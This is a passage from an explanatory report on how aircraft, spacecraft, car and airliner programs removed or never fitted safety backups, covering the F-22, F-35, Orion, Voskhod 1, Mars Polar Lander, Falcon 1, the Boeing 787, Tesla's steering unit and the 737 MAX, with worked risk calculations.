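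A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the life support team's judgment depended on its assumptions. If the air stops on one flight in 10,000 and one pilot in 100 fails to start the bottle in time, there is one such failure per million flights. If the air stops ten times as often and the awkward ring keeps one pilot in 20 from starting the bottle in time, the rate is one in 20,000 flights, or 50 times higher. An automatic standby that worked 99 times in 100 would cut that rate by a factor of 100. The team could have made the same calculation with its own estimates, but the advisory board found that nobody had done a statistical analysis of the system's risk.

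### The breathing problems and the Alaska crash

From 2008, F-22 pilots reported an unusual number of incidents resembling hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. Investigators could usually trace such incidents in other fighters to a broken part, a blocked hose or a faulty mask, but most of those in the F-22 had no known cause. The Air Force grounded the fleet in May 2011 and let it fly again that September, with extra inspections and monitoring.

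The USAF Scientific Advisory Board considered two explanations, too little oxygen and something toxic in the air. The second was plausible partly because the program had also removed the early design's chemical and biological filter from the air supply during development, leaving only particle filters. Investigators assessed 759 chemicals associated with the aircraft and had detected 126 of them in ground and flight tests by January 2012. The levels were far below those known to cause harm, but the board wanted the work to continue.

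As the report was going to print, the board added a note about a different explanation. An Air Force task force had found that the breathing valve and the pilot's life support equipment could, under certain conditions, interact to restrict normal breathing. The study's chairman, retired general Gregory Martin, told a House subcommittee that by September 2012 the task force believed it had found a root cause (Martin, 2012, *F-22 Pilot Physiological Issues*).

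If the task force was right, the missing standby system did not cause the pilots' symptoms. A standby system might not even have relieved them, because its gas would probably have reached the mask through the same valve. Another cost-saving decision looks more relevant. Around 2001, the program office replaced the life support clothing that its contractor had developed for the F-22 with a government set called Combat Edge. Because Combat Edge was already certified, the office saw no need to test it end to end in the F-22. The advisory board did not blame this decision for the symptoms, but such a test could have revealed a bad interaction between the valve and the clothing.

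An F-22 crashed on a night flight in Alaska in November 2010, killing its pilot, and the oxygen system was at first suspected as the cause. After the Air Force recovered the data recorder, the USAF Scientific Advisory Board stated that the oxygen system had not caused the crash and stopped treating the crash as a main case.

The Air Force's accident investigation board found that a bleed air leak led to an automatic shutdown of the air supply, which stopped the oxygen generator. The board's president still blamed the pilot, who he thought had fixed his attention on the emergency, lost track of the aircraft's attitude and acted too late to recover from the dive. In 2013, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the facts in the board's report did not support this conclusion to the required standard of proof.

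These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A fault elsewhere may have stopped the oxygen generator, in which case the generator did not start the accident, but the pilot still had to deal with the loss of air. An automatic backup would have spared him one urgent task, but nobody has shown that it would have saved him. The crash is therefore not good evidence that deleting the backup in 1992 killed anyone.

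Deleting the F-22's automatic backup oxygen supply looks like a mistake even without the crash or the unexplained symptoms. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board's first recommendation was to install an automatic backup, and it suggested that the backup supply pure oxygen unless investigators could rule out contamination of the generator's output. The Air Force had already begun fitting a larger activation ring, and it later retrofitted an automatic backup, about two decades after the life support team had deleted the original.

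### What the F-35 program removed

The F-35 program removed several fire-protection devices. Some limited how much flammable liquid escaped after a hit, and others put out the flames.

| Equipment | Purpose | Weight saved | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire suppression in five of six dry bays | Put out fires in compartments near fuel and other flammable liquids | Unclear | By 2007 |
| Liner in one fuel tank | Limit the fuel that pours into the engine after a hit | 48 pounds | By 2007 |
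| Fuses on the "fueldraulic" lines | Cut off the fuel when a damaged line leaks heavily | 9 pounds | 2008 |
| Coolant shutoff valve | Stop flammable coolant from feeding a fire | 2 pounds | 2008 |

A dry bay is a compartment that normally holds no fuel. A bullet or missile fragment can pass through a tank and into the bay, where leaking fuel meets wiring or hot equipment. The fueldraulic system uses fuel as hydraulic fluid to move the engine's exhaust nozzle, so it adds fuel pipes near the back of the engine.

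Published accounts disagree about the dates because the program removed the equipment in two rounds. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, testers identified promising extinguishers for the dry bays in 2005 and tested the bays' fire suppression against high-explosive incendiary rounds in 2006. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, which covers fiscal year 2007, reported that the program had by then removed five of the six systems and was only considering removing the coolant valve and fueldraulic shutoffs. The office's 2012 report dated all the removals to 2008. The 2007 account is more reliable for the extinguishers because DOT&E recorded their removal before 2008.

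Sources disagree on how much weight the removals saved. DOT&E listed the valve at two pounds and the fuses at nine, which gives the commonly cited total of 11 pounds. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester and Lieutenant General George Trautman, who headed Marine Corps aviation, both wrote to Congress about the removals. Press coverage of their letters reported savings of 11 pounds and $1.4 million per aircraft, but included the five fire suppression systems in the 11 pounds, which would leave no weight for those systems. Some sources give a total of 43 pounds, which would make sense if the fire suppression systems weighed the other 32, but this is a guess.

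The test office, DOT&E, objected before the second round of removals. Its director of live-fire testing sent the program a memo urging it to reconsider its removal of the dry bay systems. In the 2007 report, DOT&E recommended restoring those systems and the fuel tank liner, and keeping the shutoffs that the program was considering removing. Live-fire tests that year also showed that hits on the F-35's composite skin were more likely to start fires than engineers had predicted, but the program still removed the shutoffs.

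The F-35 program was short of money as well as overweight. In 2007 it canceled two test aircraft and moved some testing to ground laboratories to rebuild the financial reserve held by its main contractor, Lockheed Martin. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, warned that this would cause more faults to emerge late in the program.

### The fires in the live-fire tests

In a live-fire test that DOT&E reported in 2012, testers shot at an F-35A and ruptured a coolant line just below the cockpit. The test aircraft, like the production design, had no valve to shut off the coolant, which leaked at 2.2 gallons per minute and fed a sustained fire. The F-35 program judged that a similar hit in flight would probably incapacitate the pilot immediately and destroy the aircraft.

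The test showed that the F-35 needed a coolant shutoff, but it did not show that the valve the program had removed was good enough. Shutoff systems on other aircraft typically react only to leaks of about 6 gallons per minute, and a valve with that setting would have stayed open while the coolant burned. To stop this fire, engineers would need a valve that reacted at about 2 gallons per minute without frequent false alarms, which could cut off cooling to electronics that were working properly.

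The fuel-line test is even harder to cite as evidence against removing the fueldraulic fuses, because the early aircraft used in the test still had them. Fragments damaged the system, but fuel leaked too slowly to trip the fuses, and the fire kept burning.

In engine tests that DOT&E described in 2013, however, three of four shots at external parts containing fuel caused massive leaks, and one started a sustained fire. The office concluded that a shutoff could make the fueldraulic system much less vulnerable. So the fuses probably had some value, but less than a list of missing parts would suggest.

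The evidence is better for the fuel tank liner, which gets less attention. When testers hit the tank without the liner, large amounts of fuel leaked into the engine, and tests with the liner showed that it worked. A 2005 engine test had already shown that the engine could not tolerate the amount of fuel expected after some gunfire hits at low altitude and high speed, but the program did not change the design in response. Later tests showed that the engine could survive a range of smaller leaks, like those from missile fragments, but did not simulate those gunfire hits.

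In January 2013, a fueldraulic line failed on a British F-35B in Florida, and the 25 F-35Bs then in use for testing and training were grounded for nearly four weeks. The removals did not cause the failure. Investigators ruled out a design fault and found six parts that did not meet specifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cause of F-35B Fuel Issue Identified*. The manufacturer had crimped the hoses badly. DOT&E pointed out, though, that the failure could have led to an engine fire and that an effective shutoff would have prevented one. The fuses were meant for combat damage, but a leak from a badly made hose is also dangerous.

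### What the percentages mean

DOT&E reported that removing the coolant and fueldraulic protection made the F-35 25 percent more vulnerable. The figure came from a computer model of vulnerable area. Such models usually multiply each component's exposed area by the chance that a hit there destroys the aircraft, then add up the results.

Vulnerability here means the likelihood that an aircraft is lost once it has been hit. If enemy fire would have destroyed 40 of every 100 F-35s it hit, a 25 percent increase in vulnerability would raise this to 50. It would not change the number of aircraft hit, which depends on stealth, tactics and the opponent. The program's assessments were also coarse. They counted an aircraft as lost if it needed 55 minutes to get back to friendly lines but could fly for only 45, even though some pilots would need much less time.

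The other well-known figure is the 12 percent reduction in vulnerability that restoring the coolant valve alone might bring. If the original design has a vulnerability of 100, the removals raise it to 125, and a 12 percent reduction lowers it to 110. By this rough comparison, the valve would account for 15 of the 25 added points but only 2 of the 11 pounds removed. The exact split is doubtful because DOT&E published the figures a year apart, and the 12 percent is an average over all threats and versions and may assume a better valve than the original. Still, the comparison suggests that the valve was a poor choice for removal if the aim was to save the most weight for the least added risk.

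The F-35 had to be less vulnerable than older aircraft. The program examined four threats: two kinds of missile fragment, a 30 mm high-explosive incendiary round and a shoulder-launched missile. No version met the requirement for the 30 mm round, and the F-35A and F-35C also fell short against the fragments. The F-35B did better against fragments, mainly because it carries less fuel and its lift fan provides some shielding. According to DOT&E, restoring the dry bay fire suppression, the valve and the fuses together could bring all three versions into compliance for all four threats.

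### The program's defense

The program formally defended the removals as a trade between weight, cost and risk that its steering board had approved. After the 2012 tests, the program office still accepted the added risk from the fueldraulic lines. Supporters could also argue that a stealth fighter should seldom get hit, and that a fuse adds weight to every aircraft on every flight.

The removals reportedly saved $1.4 million per aircraft, or $140 million for 100 aircraft. If an F-35 costs about $100 million, the removals save money overall as long as they lead to fewer than 1.4 extra losses. With a 25 percent increase in vulnerability, they break even if enemy fire would otherwise have destroyed between five and six of the 100 aircraft. By this rough estimate, the removals save money in a long peace but could easily lose money in a major war.

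This calculation omits the pilots' lives, which would strengthen the case against the removals, and the value of a lighter aircraft, which would weaken it. Counting the removal of the dry bay systems, which the 25 percent figure leaves out, would lower the break-even point. Even so, the argument depends mostly on how often the F-35 will be hit, which live-fire testers cannot determine.

The test office's pessimism is another defense, but it does not explain away the coolant fire or excuse the missed requirement. Australian Aviation's *JSF faces another scathing report* relayed a comment from an Aviation Week blog that it is DOT&E's job to be pessimistic about new programs, which is a fair reason to read its adjectives with caution. But the program itself concluded that the pilot and aircraft would probably be lost in the coolant fire, and it had accepted the missed requirement as part of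 the specification.

### Whether the F-35 program put anything back

After the coolant fire, the steering board told the program to reconsider a shutoff valve, and the program asked Lockheed Martin for a design that could detect small leaks. DOT&E, which had repeatedly recommended reinstalling a valve, reported that there was no decision by the end of 2013. The program was not considering the fueldraulic fuses.

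By October 2013, weight was no longer a convincing reason to leave the valve out of the F-35A. The aircraft was 341 pounds below its limit, so a two-pound valve would have used about 0.6 percent of the margin, and the valve and the 48-pound liner together only about 15 percent. The difficulty had become technical, because the old type of valve was not sensitive enough and engineers had to develop a new one. If the program had kept the valve in 2008, engineers would at least have had a valve to improve.

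The program did redesign the fuel tank protection that had fallen short in the 2009 tests. Problems with that system and the tank vents had kept the F-35 at least 25 miles from known lightning, which interfered with ordinary training. (The airframe's fasteners, chosen to save weight, were not lightning tolerant either.) A missing coolant valve doesn't disrupt peacetime training, which may be one reason the program was slower to replace it.

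In February 2024, the test office issued its final assessment of the F-35 in a classified report that combined the results of operational and live-fire testing, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month.

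## What did spacecraft programs give up to meet weight, cost and launch dates?

Spacecraft programs have given up backup systems, landing airbags, ejection seats, pressure suits and a radio link. The best documented case is Orion, a capsule that Lockheed Martin began developing for NASA in 2006 to carry astronauts to the Moon. In 2007, engineers stripped Orion's design of nearly everything a lunar mission could do without, then decided what to put back. The program's managers came to believe that this made the capsule safer. NASA's outside safety advisers had doubts, and its auditors objected to how the agency reviewed the redesign.

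### Why Orion was too heavy

Orion was part of Constellation, NASA's program to return people to the Moon. Orion's weight limit depended on its rocket, Ares I, which other teams were still designing.

In January 2007, officials wanted to cut about 1,350 kg from Orion, mainly to protect a reserve of 3,600 to 4,500 kg, SpaceNews reported. They did not seem alarmed. Scott Horowitz, NASA's head of exploration systems, said that Ares I had "more than sufficient performance" to lift the capsule. The possible weight savings he mentioned included changes to the heat shield, the electronics and the maximum size of a crew member.

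By spring, project manager Skip Hatfield said Orion was back within its weight requirements, according to Malik's *Tossing Orion* (2007). The biggest weight saving came from enclosing the service module, which holds the engine and power supply, in a shell that would fall away during launch, a change that did not require giving up any safeguard.

In June, however, a design analysis found that the current version, called the 606, was well over both of its limits. The figures come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *More Stringent Entrance Criteria Needed for Project Life-Cycle Reviews* (2008):

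| Measure | Target | The 606 design | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective payload mass | 50,250 lb | 55,772 lb | 5,522 lb (11%) |
| Weight at lift-off | 66,504 lb | 70,891 lb | 4,387 lb (7%) |

Even these figures may understate the problem, because a lift-off target that Harris reported that July in *Orion weight saving refinements continue* was about 2,000 pounds lower.

Effective payload mass measures the burden on the rocket, so safety equipment dropped early in the flight counts for less than its full weight. Orion's launch abort system, a small rocket that pulls the crew away from a failing booster, weighed over 6,000 kg but added only about 760 kg to the effective payload, because Orion would drop it well before reaching orbit.

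Flights to the Moon were harder to launch than flights to the International Space Station because Orion would carry 10,973 pounds more propellant. Ares I had little performance to spare. That October, Harris reported in *Saving spaceship Orion* that the rocket's planned trajectory had improved to "-11x100" nautical miles. The negative number means that the low point of the path was 11 nautical miles below the Earth's surface, so Orion would have had to finish the climb with its own engine or fall back. The parachutes also limited the crew module's weight, because they had to slow it for landing.

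### How the zero base vehicle method worked

Designers had usually given safety-critical systems two backups. Hatfield told Defense Daily that this practice had become "almost a dogma". His team told designers to assume only one backup and then report how much their systems weighed.

On June 8, 2007, the project managers at NASA and Lockheed Martin signed a memo describing a redesign of the whole vehicle. It went roughly as follows:

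1. Engineers removed every component and function that was not vital to the lunar mission and recorded each one in a database. They called what was left the zero base vehicle.
2. They looked for the parts whose failure would kill the crew or end the mission.
3. They ranked the removed items by their value for safety, robustness and the mission, taking into account the available weight, power and cooling.
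4. They put items back in two rounds of "buy-backs". The first round was for safety, and the second was for everything else in the database.

Sydney Do described the method in a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and compared mass to a currency that engineers spend on fault tolerance where it is worth most. In *Orion Systems Engineering Lessons Learned*, Do (2009) also noted that the exercise uncovered safety-critical areas missing from the written requirements.

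Accounts differ on how far the engineers stripped the design. According to Do, the vehicle had zero fault tolerance, so any one failure could be fatal. But Bob Armstrong of the Constellation program, whom Harris quoted in October 2007, said that safety-critical items could still survive one failure. He said that only mission-critical systems, whose loss would end the mission without killing anyone, were cut to zero fault tolerance. His account, which makes the method less radical than its name suggests, is probably more reliable because he worked on the program and was describing it at the time.

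The team did not always put back a full copy of what it had removed. Hatfield said that in most cases the engineers found they didn't need the second backup, and that a simpler and much lighter device could do the job in an emergency. The project was also working on an emergency return mode, which would bring the crew home if Orion lost its active cooling or computers.

Some of the removals led to further savings. With fewer electronics boxes, Orion needed less power, so its solar arrays and radiators could be smaller. Engineers could make these reductions because nearly all of the design was still open. The redesign took place in the summer and fall of 2007, before the preliminary design review, which was in September 2009 according to Do.

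### Could one backup be safer than two?

The boldest claim for the method is that it produced a "single fault tolerant system which is better than a two fault" tolerant one. Do quoted this without saying who said it.

Constellation's managers made a similar claim under their own names. NASA's *Constellation Program Lessons Learned* (2011) called the method a breakthrough that made Orion safer and more reliable than designing strictly to requirements could have. It said the redesign made Orion better able to minimize the chance of losing a crew. The managers listed tools including probabilistic risk assessment (estimating how likely each chain of failures is and adding up the results) and failure modes and effects analysis (working out what happens when each part fails). But they gave no risk figures for the vehicle before and after the redesign, so readers can't check the improvement.

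The claim is plausible, because extra backups add parts that can fail or interfere with one another, and identical backups can all fail from a common cause. Suppose a cooling pump breaks down on 1 flight in 100, and contaminated coolant stops every pump of the same type on 1 flight in 1,000. With two identical spare pumps, the crew still loses cooling on about 1 flight in 1,000, almost always because of contamination. Now suppose the engineers replace both spares with a single small tank of water that carries heat away by evaporating. The tank works 19 times in 20, and the contamination doesn't affect it. The crew then loses cooling on about 1 flight in 1,800.

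The method can also put the same weight to better use. Suppose a pump fails on 1 flight in 100, a computer on 1 in 1,000 and a valve on 1 in 100,000. Losing any of these functions kills the crew. Each backup weighs 100 kg and fails as often as the original, failures are independent, and the engineers have 300 kg to spend:

| How the engineers spend 300 kg | Risk to the crew per flight | Risk if the valve really fails on 1 flight in 1,000 |
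|---|---|---|
| One backup for each part | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Two for the pump, one for the computer, none for the valve | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the estimates are right, concentrating the backups makes the vehicle about eight times safer than giving every part one backup. But if the engineers have badly misjudged the valve, it makes the vehicle about ten times more dangerous. Uniform backups waste weight, but they protect against mistakes in the analysis.

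### The safety panel's doubts

Designers usually include backups and safety systems from the start. On Orion, each safety feature had to "earn its way in", meaning that designers had to show that its benefit justified its weight and cost. In its *Annual Report for 2007* (2008), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, warned that this approach might not protect the crew against "unknown unknowns", hazards that nobody recognizes until the spacecraft is flying.

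The panel compared Orion to the Harrier, a jet that can take off and land vertically. Such aircraft generally have worse safety records than conventional ones, which the panel blamed on the pressure to save weight. In its view, their margins were enough for the hazards engineers had anticipated but not for those that appeared in service. The comparison is only suggestive, because vertical landing is itself difficult and we can't tell from the Harrier's record how much of the danger came from saving weight.

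The panel was also concerned that a feature might be bought back because its advocate was persuasive, or stay out because the people listening had other priorities. Constellation's tight budget made this worse. The panel complained that it had heard about the method too late to influence it, and formally asked NASA to explain how the method kept the total risk acceptable.

NASA's chief safety officer reported that the redesigned Orion included all the safety-critical buy-backs and the high-priority ones for mission success. This is reassuring if the engineers labeled the right items as safety-critical. The F-22's oxygen generator was labeled less critical because it nominally had backups, so it received less attention.

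The panel called its concerns initial impressions and planned to study the method further in 2008. SpaceNews reported that the panel's chairman also praised Constellation for continuing to use early hazard and risk analysis.

Orion's managers had planned to use Constellation's financial reserves to reduce risks, but budget cuts and other demands quickly consumed the money. NASA says that the program scaled back this work and then eliminated it, and that "risk accrued as a result". So even if the redesign made Orion safer, the program was also cutting other work meant to reduce risk.

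### A review of the wrong vehicle

The Inspector General's office objected to the review process. NASA had scheduled a system definition review for that summer to check whether the design was ready for the next phase. The managers knew in June that the 606 was too heavy and that another version, the 607, would replace it. They still reviewed the 606 from July 11 to August 30 and declared the review successful, while a separate group worked on the 607.

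Lockheed Martin received an award fee of $41.4 million, which depended partly on holding the review by August 31. NASA said the fee did not affect when it scheduled the review. NASA had also marked the company down for failing to manage and track Orion's mass, but still graded it "excellent" overall, which earned it the maximum fee available.

In a review of this kind, specialists from across NASA go through the technical documents and file a formal notice wherever something is missing or conflicts with a requirement. The 607 did not get such a review at this stage. The review board recorded in its minutes that there would be relatively little time to examine the new design. This was a serious omission because engineers had just removed many of the vehicle's backups. On the F-22, two teams had each removed a backup, and each removal made the other more dangerous. A full review might have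 caught a similar mistake on Orion. The Orion project did at least keep all of its removals in one database, which the F-22 teams apparently did not.

NASA's independent reviewers refused to do their own assessment on the 606, which their chairman called irrelevant. That December they were briefed on the 607 and recommended that the project proceed, but they listed significant unresolved problems, including threats to the weight margin, vibration from Ares I, and the lack of an adequate definition of "loss of crew". The last problem weakens the safety claim, because it is hard to show that a redesign has reduced the probability of losing a crew if reviewers are not satisfied with the definition.

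NASA's associate administrator for exploration defended the decision, saying that technical experts from across the agency had examined the 607 extensively. The auditors eventually accepted that later reviews had met the intent of their recommendation, and praised the project for postponing its preliminary design review until the design was ready. The NASA Office of Inspector General identified no removed part that made Orion unsafe, so its report is evidence of a weak review but not of a bad design.

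NASA's chief engineer raised a more basic objection, that the design had no technical baseline yet. If he was right, Orion's engineers were still choosing a design, and the removals do not strictly count as late. But the 606 had some official standing, because it had passed a requirements review in March with a recommendation to take it into the next review, so Orion is best treated as a borderline case.

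### The landing airbags

Orion's early designs included airbags to cushion a landing on solid ground, and in the spring of 2007 NASA was dropping scale models to compare airbag shapes. As late as July, the first crewed flight was due to land at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The project then removed the airbags midway through the redesign. In October, Harris described a study of whether to keep them after all. NASA had quadrupled a contract for that study to find ways to deal with the airbags' weight.

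NASA did not bring the airbags back as the normal way to land. Orion comes down in the ocean, where the water helps cushion the impact. This is a reasonable substitute as long as the capsule reaches the water, but an emergency could bring it down on land. Removing the airbags therefore differs from removing a second backup computer, because NASA also changed how the mission ended so that the crew would seldom need them.

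### What Orion's flights can tell us

Orion's flights are a poor test of the 2007 redesign. In February 2010 the White House announced that it was canceling Constellation, and NASA then redesigned Orion to fly on other rockets. Orion's first two space flights, in December 2014 and in November and December 2022, carried no crew, and both capsules returned safely.

On the 2022 flight, pieces of the heat shield's charred outer material broke off in a way that engineers had not predicted. NASA later traced this to gas trapped inside the material. The problem was the kind of hazard the safety panel had warned about, one that appears only when the spacecraft flies. The zero base method did not cause it, however, and designing to two-failure tolerance would not have prevented it, because capsules do not carry a second heat shield.

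Orion has flown too few times to show whether the managers' risk estimates were right. Even 24 shuttle flights without losing a crew were not enough to show that the shuttle's risk was tiny.

### Voskhod 1

In October 1964, the Soviet Union launched three men in Voskhod 1, a modified version of the one-man Vostok capsule. A Vostok cosmonaut wore a pressure suit and sat in an ejection seat. The seat could carry him away from a failing rocket early in the launch, and he also used it to leave the capsule before landing. Three people could not fit in the capsule with this equipment, so the designers left out the ejection seats and the suits.

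The main limits on Voskhod were cabin space and time. Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes the pressure on the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, to fly a three-man crew before the United States flew its two-man Gemini capsule. Because Soviet secrecy kept the reasoning out of the public record at the time, historians have had to rely on later memoirs, diaries and archives. Voskhod was a new version of Vostok, a finished spacecraft that had already flown six cosmonauts, so its missing ejection seats and spacesuits are best described as safeguards not carried over from an earlier model.

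The designers did add a rocket to soften the landing, because the crew now had to land inside the capsule, and a backup for the engine that brought the capsule out of orbit. But the crew had no means of escape if the launch rocket failed on the pad or soon after lift-off, and no suits to keep them alive if the cabin lost its air.

Voskhod 1 landed safely after about a day, but one safe landing is little evidence of how much risk its crew had taken. In 1971, three cosmonauts returning on Soyuz 11 died when a valve opened and the cabin lost its air. Like the Voskhod 1 crew, they were not wearing pressure suits. Soviet crews afterwards wore suits for launch and landing, and for several years Soyuz carried only two people, partly because the suits and their equipment took up the space for a third.

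### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared on December 3, 1999, just before its descent to the surface. It had no way to send data during the descent, so investigators could not be certain what went wrong. Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, had sent signals on the way down.

The project left out the radio link to stay within its cost and weight limits. According to the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000), by a special review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the project had reasoned that it should not spend resources on anything that didn't directly help the spacecraft land safely. It made this choice while planning the mission, so the radio link was another safeguard not carried over from an earlier spacecraft.

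The board concluded that the lander's software had probably mistaken the jolt of its unfolding legs for contact with the ground and shut down the engines about 40 meters above the surface. A radio link would not have prevented the crash, so the board accepted that leaving it out made some sense for the single project. It did not accept that argument for the Mars program as a whole, because the engineers building the next lander needed to know what had happened to this one.

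NASA canceled a similar lander planned for launch in 2001. Engineers later used its hardware for Phoenix, which transmitted data throughout its descent and landed safely in 2008.

### Falcon 1's second flight

Falcon 1 was SpaceX's first rocket. On its second flight, in March 2007, liquid oxygen began to slosh in the upper stage's tank. The sloshing made the stage swing from side to side and then roll, until the propellant no longer reached the engine properly. The engine shut down early and the rocket did not reach orbit. No one was on board.

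Baffles are plates or rings inside a tank that reduce sloshing. SpaceX had left them out of the upper stage's oxygen tank to save weight, after its simulations suggested that the control system could cope. According to Eric Berger's history *Liftoff* (2021), the company's pre-flight risk list ranked sloshing just below the top ten. It is less clear whether baffles were ever part of an agreed design, so SpaceX may have considered this safeguard but never fitted it.

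Each extra kilogram in a small rocket's upper stage reduces the payload by about a kilogram. It was easier to justify some risk on an uncrewed test flight, to find out whether the baffles were necessary, than it would have been to justify a similar risk on Orion. SpaceX added baffles afterwards. The third flight failed for a different reason, when the two stages collided after separating, and the fourth reached orbit in September 2008.

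## What has been removed from airliners, cars, medical machines and software?

Weight was behind most of the removals from fighters and spacecraft. In airliners, cars, medical machines and software, companies have more often gone without safeguards to save money, meet delivery dates or stay within a limit on computing capacity. People tend to tell the five cases below as the same story, but only those of the Boeing 787 and Tesla are clearly late removals:

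| Product | Safeguard | Classification | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 airliner | Two of three layers of lightning protection on most wing fasteners | Removed from the agreed design | Cost |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | One of two steering control units | Removed from the agreed design | Sales deadline and a chip shortage |
| Boeing 737 MAX airliner | A condition that kept flight software from acting in ordinary flight | Removed from the agreed design, but for a technical reason | Poor handling at low speed |
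| Boeing 737 MAX airliner | A second sensor for the same software | Never fitted | Simplicity and airlines' costs |
| Therac-25 radiation machine | Hardware that blocked a dangerous beam | Not carried over from an earlier model | Unrecorded, perhaps cost |
| Ariane 5 rocket | Protection against oversized numbers in guidance software | Never fitted | Computing capacity |
| Ariane 5 rocket | A full simulation with the real guidance units | A test that was cut | Technical difficulty |

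### The Boeing 787's lightning protection

Lightning hits each airliner about once a year on average. On a metal aircraft, the current usually runs along the skin and leaves without doing much damage. The 787's skin is largely carbon composite, which conducts electricity less well, so a strike can concentrate its energy in a small area. One strike near London left more than 40 holes in the fuselage of a British Airways 787, and nobody found them until the aircraft had landed in India.

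The wings need special care because they hold fuel. Tens of thousands of metal fasteners go through the wing skin, and if current jumps a gap between metal parts inside the tank, the spark could ignite fuel vapor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, originally approved a design with three layers of protection on most fasteners, according to a Seattle Times article that The Chronicle republished in late 2019:

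- An insulating cap covered the fastener's outer head.
- Copper foil in the wing skin spread the current over a wider area.
- A collar compressed as the fastener went in, which made the fit tight.

Boeing stopped installing the caps in 2014. They cracked quickly in service, and airlines had to pay to maintain tens of thousands of them. Boeing's own engineers approved the change, with little involvement from the FAA. A minority of fasteners had no collar, and Boeing fitted those with an insulating cap on the inside of the tank instead.

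The foil added weight and manufacturing cost and was expensive to repair after a lightning strike. Boeing decided to leave it out wherever lightning was unlikely to hit. In December 2018, the engineering standards body SAE International redrew its map of those areas, using reports of more than 1,000 strikes on aircraft. It moved the part of the wing behind the engines into the lowest-risk zone, which then covered almost the entire fuel tank.

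On February 22, 2019, the FAA's certification office rejected Boeing's removal of the foil. It ruled that Boeing had not shown that a fuel tank explosion was "extremely improbable", which here meant no more than three in a billion flight hours. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil and might have been unable to deliver them, so it appealed immediately. FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

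Thomas Thorson, a senior FAA safety engineer, formally objected that June. "I do not agree that delivery schedules should influence our safety decisions," he wrote. After the outer caps and the foil were removed, tens of thousands of fasteners were no longer fault tolerant. Another FAA engineer estimated that only about 10 percent of the fasteners had caps inside the tank, so each of the other 90 percent was a potential single point of failure.

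Thorson also wrote that FAA experts had found errors in how Boeing added up the risks. When the FAA first certified the 787, it considered the risk from non-fault-tolerant parts in the lowest-risk zone very low and let Boeing leave them out of the total. Even without those parts, Boeing only narrowly met the limit. By 2019 there were far more of them, and the FAA's technical staff wanted a new calculation.

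As a hypothetical example, a fastener with a 1 in 10 trillion chance per flight hour of igniting the fuel seems safe enough to ignore. But 30,000 such fasteners have a combined risk of three in a billion, which uses up the whole allowance before counting the tank's pipes, wires and fittings. Thorson estimated that with the errors corrected, the risk "would be classified as potentially unsafe".

He also objected to letting Boeing do its own safety assessment of the change for the largest model, the 787-10. The stated reason for delegating the assessment was that the FAA could not do it in time for the delivery schedule. The FAA approved the change for the 787-10 on June 28, and Boeing delivered one to the Dutch airline KLM the next day.

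Boeing replied that its understanding of lightning protection had improved, that the 787 had "several other layers of protection", and that the FAA had reviewed each change thoroughly. FAA administrator Steve Dickson told Congress that the new design had no unsafe features. But in October the FAA had asked Boeing to formally reassess the risk of a fuel tank explosion, because it was concerned about the combined effect of the design changes, manufacturing errors and some lightning protection that had worked poorly in practice.

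Boeing had a reasonable case for each removal on its own. A cap that soon cracks provides little protection, and 1,000 strike reports are a good reason to reconsider where the foil belongs. The case for removing both is weaker. Most fasteners still had the foil and the collar after Boeing dropped the caps, but removing the foil left most with only the collar. The new map also shows only where lightning tends to hit, not how well a fastener with one layer survives a strike.

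As with the shuttle, years without an accident would be little evidence of safety. At ten times the FAA's risk limit, 1,000 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would have only about one explosion every eight years.

The 787 was in full production, which affected the decision as it had not on Orion. Boeing had built 40 sets of wings before it had the FAA's approval, which made a refusal much more expensive. The FAA's managers may have reversed the ruling on its merits, but a week is little time to resolve a dispute about the combined risk of tens of thousands of parts.

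### Tesla's steering control unit

Tesla also removed a backup from models it was already selling. In late 2021, it left out one of the two electronic control units in the steering racks of some Model 3 and Model Y cars made in China, according to Reuters' *Tesla cut steering part from some cars to deal with chip shortage* (2022), citing CNBC. Tesla was trying to meet its quarterly sales goals during a global chip shortage. The change affected tens of thousands of cars for customers in China, Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany and other parts of Europe.

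CNBC based its report on two employees and internal correspondence. This is weaker evidence than an official inquiry, but the correspondence records a reason given at the time of the decision.

The control unit turns the driver's steering movements into commands for the electric power steering, according to The Drive's *Tesla Quietly Removed Steering Components From New Cars Over Chip Shortage*. Tesla considered the second unit a backup that the cars did not need for Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car can steer and control its speed but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla said in internal messages that only Level 3 cars would need the second unit and that leaving it out was not a safety issue, Teslarati reported. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver can look away until the car signals the driver to take over.

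This argument is fairly good. If the only control unit fails in a Level 2 car, the driver loses power assistance but can still turn the front wheels, because the steering wheel is mechanically connected to them. In a Level 3 car, the driver might be reading when the steering fails. But the argument assumes that Level 2 drivers pay attention and can cope with suddenly heavy steering, perhaps in the middle of a bend. The F-22's designers made a similar assumption about pilots and the emergency oxygen bottle, and it proved too optimistic.

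The known consequence is commercial. Stopford pointed out in *Tesla removes control unit due to chip shortage* that Tesla cannot give these cars Level 3 driving through a software update alone. If Tesla had fitted the second unit mainly for future self-driving, buyers lost a possible upgrade more than protection. The reports linked no accident to the missing unit. But Tesla decided not to tell its customers, so they could not weigh the loss for themselves.

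### The Boeing 737 MAX's flight software

The 737 MAX is an updated version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had removed a protection, but not the kind some accounts suggest, which is a second sensor that would have prevented this.

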